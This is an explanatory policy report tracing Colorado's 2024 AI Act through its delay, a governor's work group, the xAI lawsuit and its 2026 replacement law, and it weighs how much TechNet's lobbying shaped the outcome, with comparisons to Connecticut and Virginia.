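In August 2025, Colorado's budget director, Mark Ferrandino, said the act could cost the state government $2.5 million to $5 million a year. Governor Polis put the cost at up to $6 million, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. Both estimates cover the state's own costs, mainly as a user of AI, and exclude those of private companies.

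Representative Brianna Titone, one of the act's sponsors, told Denver7 she was stunned, because the legislature's nonpartisan staff had found in 2024 that the act needed no new funding. The staff had assumed the act did not clearly apply to existing state systems, most of which followed rules written by people. By 2025, software vendors had added generative AI to many ordinary products, and agencies disagreed about which systems the act covered, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025).

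In 2024, the Judicial Department read the act as covering any work completed by an electronic system rather than a person. It asked for seven full-time posts for 2025–26, mainly because its probation software gives people risk scores, but legislators funded half a post. The department later expected costs of at least $1.4 million. The high estimates depended partly on a broad reading that the legislature's staff did not share. But the disagreement also supports TechNet's complaint about uncertainty, because if state agencies could not agree on what the act covered, private companies might well have struggled too.

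Connecticut's analysts expected enforcement of the 2024 bill to require new staff costing about $0.9 million a year (Connecticut General Assembly, 2024), plus two posts at the state's human rights commission.

### Whether existing law was enough

O'Keefe and the Governor of Virginia shared Gilrein's preference for existing law. O'Keefe said Connecticut's discrimination statutes were already sufficient, and the Governor cited the "many laws currently in place" on discrimination, privacy and data use in his veto message. They were right that an employer cannot escape discrimination law by using software. Governor Ned Lamont's alternative in Connecticut, SB 1249, would have stated explicitly that the use of AI is no defence to a discrimination claim.

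Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont's business-friendly alternative bill would have been enforced through the state's unfair trade practices law, which lets individuals sue. It therefore included a private right of action, which TechNet was trying to keep out of Colorado's act.

Consumer Reports agreed that existing laws apply to AI but argued that cases are difficult to bring because AI systems are a "black box." January testified against SB 2 for the Chamber of Progress, partly on the grounds that it is impossible to determine whether a tool or a person caused a discriminatory outcome. Her argument unintentionally supports Consumer Reports' point, because if she is right, anyone suing under existing law may face the same difficulty.

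Suppose the Denver employer's tool rejects a qualified 58-year-old, who receives a standard rejection email, and no AI law applies. She could sue for age discrimination without knowing about the tool, and her lawyer could then demand the employer's records. But she has little reason to suspect discrimination, because she cannot see how the tool scored other applicants. Under Colorado's act, she would have learned that an AI system contributed to her rejection, and how, and could then have challenged it under existing discrimination law.

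The existing-law argument is therefore fairly strong against a new duty of care, which overlaps with what the law already prohibits. It is weak against notices and explanations, because people need that information to enforce the prohibition. Its strength against impact assessments is somewhere in between, because the risk of a lawsuit already gives companies a reason to test their tools, but only if they expect someone to discover a violation.

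## What happened to the bills, and TechNet's part in it

### Colorado passes a law and promises to change it

Colorado passed SB 24-205 despite TechNet's objections. TechNet wrote to Senator Rodriguez in April 2024 and to the bill's House sponsors on May 4. The legislature passed the bill within days of the second letter, and Governor Polis signed it on May 17. A week later, TechNet and fifteen other groups complained in the *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that the "overwhelming majority of our concerns remain unaddressed".

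The groups said the bill had passed in under four weeks, and that they often had to watch amendments in Connecticut to learn what would reach Colorado a week or two later. By then Connecticut's bill had failed, which left Colorado with a law that no other state had, although the sponsors had tried to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

When Polis signed the bill, he said it created a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In June, he, Attorney General Weiser and Rodriguez promised in a public letter to revise it. TechNet's early letters may have contributed to that promise, but the law's sponsor and its future enforcer had both agreed to narrow it months before TechNet presented its requests to the task force.

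### The failed rewrite of May 2025

Rodriguez filed his revision, SB 25-318, on April 28, 2025, about ten days before the session ended. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025), the bill would have removed the duty of care along with requirements on impact assessments and reporting. It would also have delayed the law until 2027, and until 2029 for certain small businesses. Critics still thought that "consequential decision" was too broad and that some of the monitoring was not technically feasible.

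The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025) shows that Ruthie Barko of TechNet asked the Senate's business committee for amendments on May 5, while TechNet's local partner, the Colorado Technology Association, opposed the bill outright. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), Weiser recommended a delay and warned against adding "unnecessary and problematic obligations" too early. Rodriguez then moved to kill his own bill, and the committee agreed, 5 to 2.

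A last attempt to postpone the 2024 law also failed after Representative Titone filibustered. The business groups that had rejected SB 25-318 now faced the original law, which was stricter and would take effect in nine months.

### The special session of August 2025

Polis called a special session mainly to close a budget gap and put the AI law on its agenda. The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora asked legislators to stop the law from taking effect, citing jobs and implementation costs, according to Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025).

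Legislators introduced four competing bills. Consumer groups backed SB 25B-004, a rewrite by Rodriguez and Titone. Industry groups preferred HB 25B-1008, which would have repealed nearly all of the 2024 law and kept a few disclosure requirements. Andrew Wood testified for TechNet that SB 25B-004 needed amending, and so did Colorado's information technology and economic development offices, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-004* (2025).

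By Sunday, August 24, leading Democrats thought they had a deal. According to Simon (2025) in *Colorado's AI Act*, Rodriguez had offered a three-month delay and dropped a requirement that deployers list the twenty personal characteristics that most influenced an adverse decision. The deal collapsed over *joint and several liability*, which lets a court make either of two responsible companies pay the whole amount. If a court had ordered the Denver employer and its software vendor to pay $500,000 and the employer was insolvent, the 30-person vendor could have had to pay all of it, even if the employer was mostly at fault.

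The bill had included exceptions to this liability, but Rodriguez removed them during the Senate debate. He later withdrew the liability provision itself, but too late to save the deal. The Colorado Sun reported that he told the Senate "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". He did not name TechNet. TechNet probably shared the objection, because its members include many software developers, who had the most to lose, but the hearing record shows only that it wanted amendments.

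On Monday, Rodriguez replaced the bill's text with a delay of the AI Act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Titone took her name off the bill in protest. The Senate passed it 35 to 0 and the House 48 to 14, and Polis signed it on August 28, according to FastDemocracy (2025), a site that tracks legislation.

Simon argued that this was not a victory for the industry, because every duty in the law survived and the sponsors had already offered three of the five months of delay. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) warned that the delay gave the industry another session to weaken or repeal the law. That warning proved correct, though Oduro's organisation, Data & Society, had supported the rewrite.

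### A work group without TechNet's lobbyist

In October 2025, Polis appointed a second group to find a compromise. The first had included four lawmakers and several lobbyists, among them Barko. The new one had 19 voting members and, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado's lingering AI law* (2025), no lawmakers or lobbyists. But one member, Loren Furman, the president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, had registered to lobby on both of Rodriguez's 2025 bills.

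The rule against lobbyists probably kept Barko out of the group, and news accounts of it mention no one from TechNet. TechNet's member companies may still have been represented, because one of the group's three blocs consisted of AI developers. The Chamber's role is much clearer, because it had proposed a similar format in August, as the Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado's AI regulations* (2025) noted, and Furman had also suggested the professional facilitator.

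The group met privately and announced a unanimous framework on March 17, 2026. The framework replaced joint and several liability with liability based on each company's share of the fault. Companies would have 90 days to cure violations, and individuals would get no new right to sue, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026).

### The lawsuit

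Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Weiser on April 9, 2026 to block the 2024 law, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the case on April 24. Their argument differed from TechNet's, which was mostly about vague terms and burdens. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), xAI claimed the law forced developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The company also objected that the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

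Enforcement stopped after Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked for a pause and a magistrate judge granted it on April 27 (Chung, 2026, *Minute Order*). The judge did not rule that the law was unconstitutional. The order barred Weiser from investigating or penalising violations that occurred up to 14 days after a future ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. It also covered any replacement law passed that session. After Polis signed a replacement, xAI had until June 11 to seek an injunction.

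The work group had finished the framework three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot have caused it. The lawsuit may explain why legislators moved so quickly afterwards, and why consumer groups had little reason to hold out for the old law.

### SB 26-189

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced the replacement on May 1, twelve days before the session ended. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists no TechNet witness at the Senate hearing on May 5, although the committee accepted written testimony. The Colorado Technology Association and the ACLU of Colorado supported the bill, while Consumer Reports and several labour groups wanted amendments. Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026) lists the Chamber as a supporter, but the official record lists Furman as asking for changes.

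The Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14. The table compares the law with what TechNet and its partners requested in 2024.

| Request in 2024 | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|
| Clarify "substantial factor" | Covers a tool that "materially influences" a decision: it must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people |
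| Exempt preparatory tasks | Exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for human review |
| Narrow "consequential decision" | Still includes employment and education opportunities; covers prices and terms only if they are likely to restrict access seriously |
| End mandatory reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Ends them |
| Give the attorney general records only if he has reasonable cause | Ends impact assessments, but companies must keep compliance records for three years |
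| Turn appeals into complaints to the attorney general | Keeps human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Restore the right to cure | Gives companies 60 days if a cure is possible, until 2030; knowing or repeated violations need not qualify |
| Close the "backdoor" to private lawsuits | Creates no new private right of action |
| Delay the law | Starts on January 1, 2027 |

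The legislature also removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). TechNet and its partners had asked for less, since their December 2024 draft kept the duty of care.

They lost on appeals. The Denver employer must still tell applicants about its hiring tool, explain a rejection within 30 days and let them correct wrong data. If a rejected applicant asks for human review, the reviewer must have training, the authority to overturn the decision and enough information to avoid simply deferring to the tool. But the employer no longer has to check whether the tool marks down older applicants. The new law gives the 58-year-old applicant much of the information she would need for a discrimination claim, but does less to prevent discrimination.

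The phrase "commercially reasonable" could considerably weaken the right to human review. The Denver employer would have trouble arguing that a day or two of reviews is unreasonable. A national retailer with thousands of appeals would have a stronger case, though it could also afford more staff.

Lawyers disagree about how far the scope shrank. Davis Wright Tremaine calls it significantly narrower, while Marmor and colleagues say the law covers more kinds of technology, because it no longer requires a tool to infer anything from data. A simple program that rejects any applicant whose answer falls outside a set range could qualify. The law also protects people outside Colorado who apply for opportunities there, so a Dallas resident applying for the Denver job would be covered. TechNet had asked for narrower definitions, but the legislature made the law broader on these two points.

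The legislature also made changes to the work group's plan that companies would not have welcomed. It cut the cure period from 90 days to 60 and added the 2030 expiry date after Rodriguez called the longer version a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026). It voided contract terms that make one company pay for another's discrimination, although The Sum & Substance had reported that the work group's framework would leave contract terms alone.

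Some of the remaining arguments are now before the attorney general's office, which must write rules on disclosures by January 1, 2027 and can also clarify what "materially influence" means. BSA submitted comments on the planned rules in July 2026.

### Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut's 2024 bill passed the Senate 24 to 12 but stalled in the House, according to CBIA's *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill* (2025). Governor Lamont had threatened to veto the bill, but it never reached him, contrary to some reports that he vetoed it. In an interview quoted in the Colorado industry letter, he said that "you shouldn't have one state doing it" and that states should act together. If he had supported the bill, Connecticut and Colorado would probably have had similar laws by the summer of 2024, and TechNet would have found it harder to argue that Colorado was alone.

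The 2025 bill passed the Senate too, and again failed in the House. Lamont's administration still opposed it. O'Keefe, his economic development commissioner, told legislators that federal standards would be best and common regional rules second best. TechNet had opposed the regulatory parts in both years, but a veto threat is enough to explain the bill's failure, since House leaders had little reason to spend time on a bill the governor would reject.

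In Virginia, Governor Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 on March 24, 2025. He argued in his veto message that the bill would discourage investment and new jobs, that its framework was too rigid for a fast-changing technology, and that it would be hardest on startups without large compliance departments. He also cited an executive order on AI that he had already issued. TechNet made similar arguments, but so did most of the industry, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked him directly for a veto. The evidence that TechNet influenced him is much weaker than the evidence of its influence in Colorado.

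### How much TechNet's lobbying mattered

At the May 2026 hearing, Rodriguez told senators that his law had not withstood the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending to influence AI policy. He gave no figure but said the money could have built a new wing of the Capitol.

The most widely quoted number comes from Axios' *Big Tech wins in delay of Colorado's AI transparency bill* (2025), which reported that more than 100 companies and organisations had hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's special-session bill. Bzdek's newspaper column, *The big winner of the special session?* (2025), attributed all 150 to the tech industry and said Axios had named TechNet among those that hired several lobbyists.

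The first part is wrong. An early list of registrations in FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) includes lobbyists for the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado AFL-CIO, which both supported the bill. It also includes lobbyists for United Airlines, mortgage lenders, health insurers and an association of Colorado's towns and cities. Some clients were only monitoring the bill.

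TechNet has four of the 47 entries on that list, for one lobbying firm and three people. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) lists six TechNet entries on SB 25-318, including Barko. The same outside firm and its lobbyists also represented the state's bankers and its bioscience association on that bill. So TechNet made a serious effort, but its lobbyists were a small part of the total. Registration counts are weak evidence of who persuaded anyone.

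Business groups gave a different account of the replacement. Furman told senators in May 2026 that a compromise was possible "when you put the right people in the room". Adam Fox, a consumer advocate who had also served on the work group, agreed that all sides had made concessions, and the ACLU called the bill an important step. That counts against the idea that the industry simply bought the result. But the consumer side bargained from a weak position, because the governor disliked the old law and the federal government was attacking it. Rodriguez said of the new bill, "It's not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that". He was more conciliatory at the signing nine days later. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time".

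Several other causes would have put pressure on the law without TechNet:

- **The governor.** Polis, a former tech entrepreneur, had reservations from the start. He supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws and told the second work group that "Colorado should not go it alone".
- **Hospitals, universities and public bodies.** The Colorado Hospital Association signed the 2024 letter, and the University of Northern Colorado, Denver Health and the county sheriffs all sought amendments to SB 25-318. State agencies worried about their own costs.
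- **The federal government.** President Trump's order of December 2025 singled out Colorado's law, and Rodriguez himself said the new bill responded to Washington's change of direction.

The final text supports the second explanation in particular. It largely exempts health care organisations covered by federal privacy law, treats insurers that follow existing state rules on algorithms as compliant, and spares some lenders from sending duplicate notices. These provisions were not among TechNet's main requests in 2024, so other lobbies must have shaped parts of the law.

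The best evidence for TechNet's influence is how much of its December 2024 list became law. But TechNet wrote that list with the Chamber and the Colorado Technology Association, and Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had already suggested several of the items in June. The Chamber has a stronger claim to credit for the final compromise, since it proposed the kind of group that negotiated it and its president took part in the negotiations. TechNet's clearest contribution came earlier, when it helped keep the law in dispute through 2025. That gave the Chamber, the governor and the federal government time to act before the law took effect.
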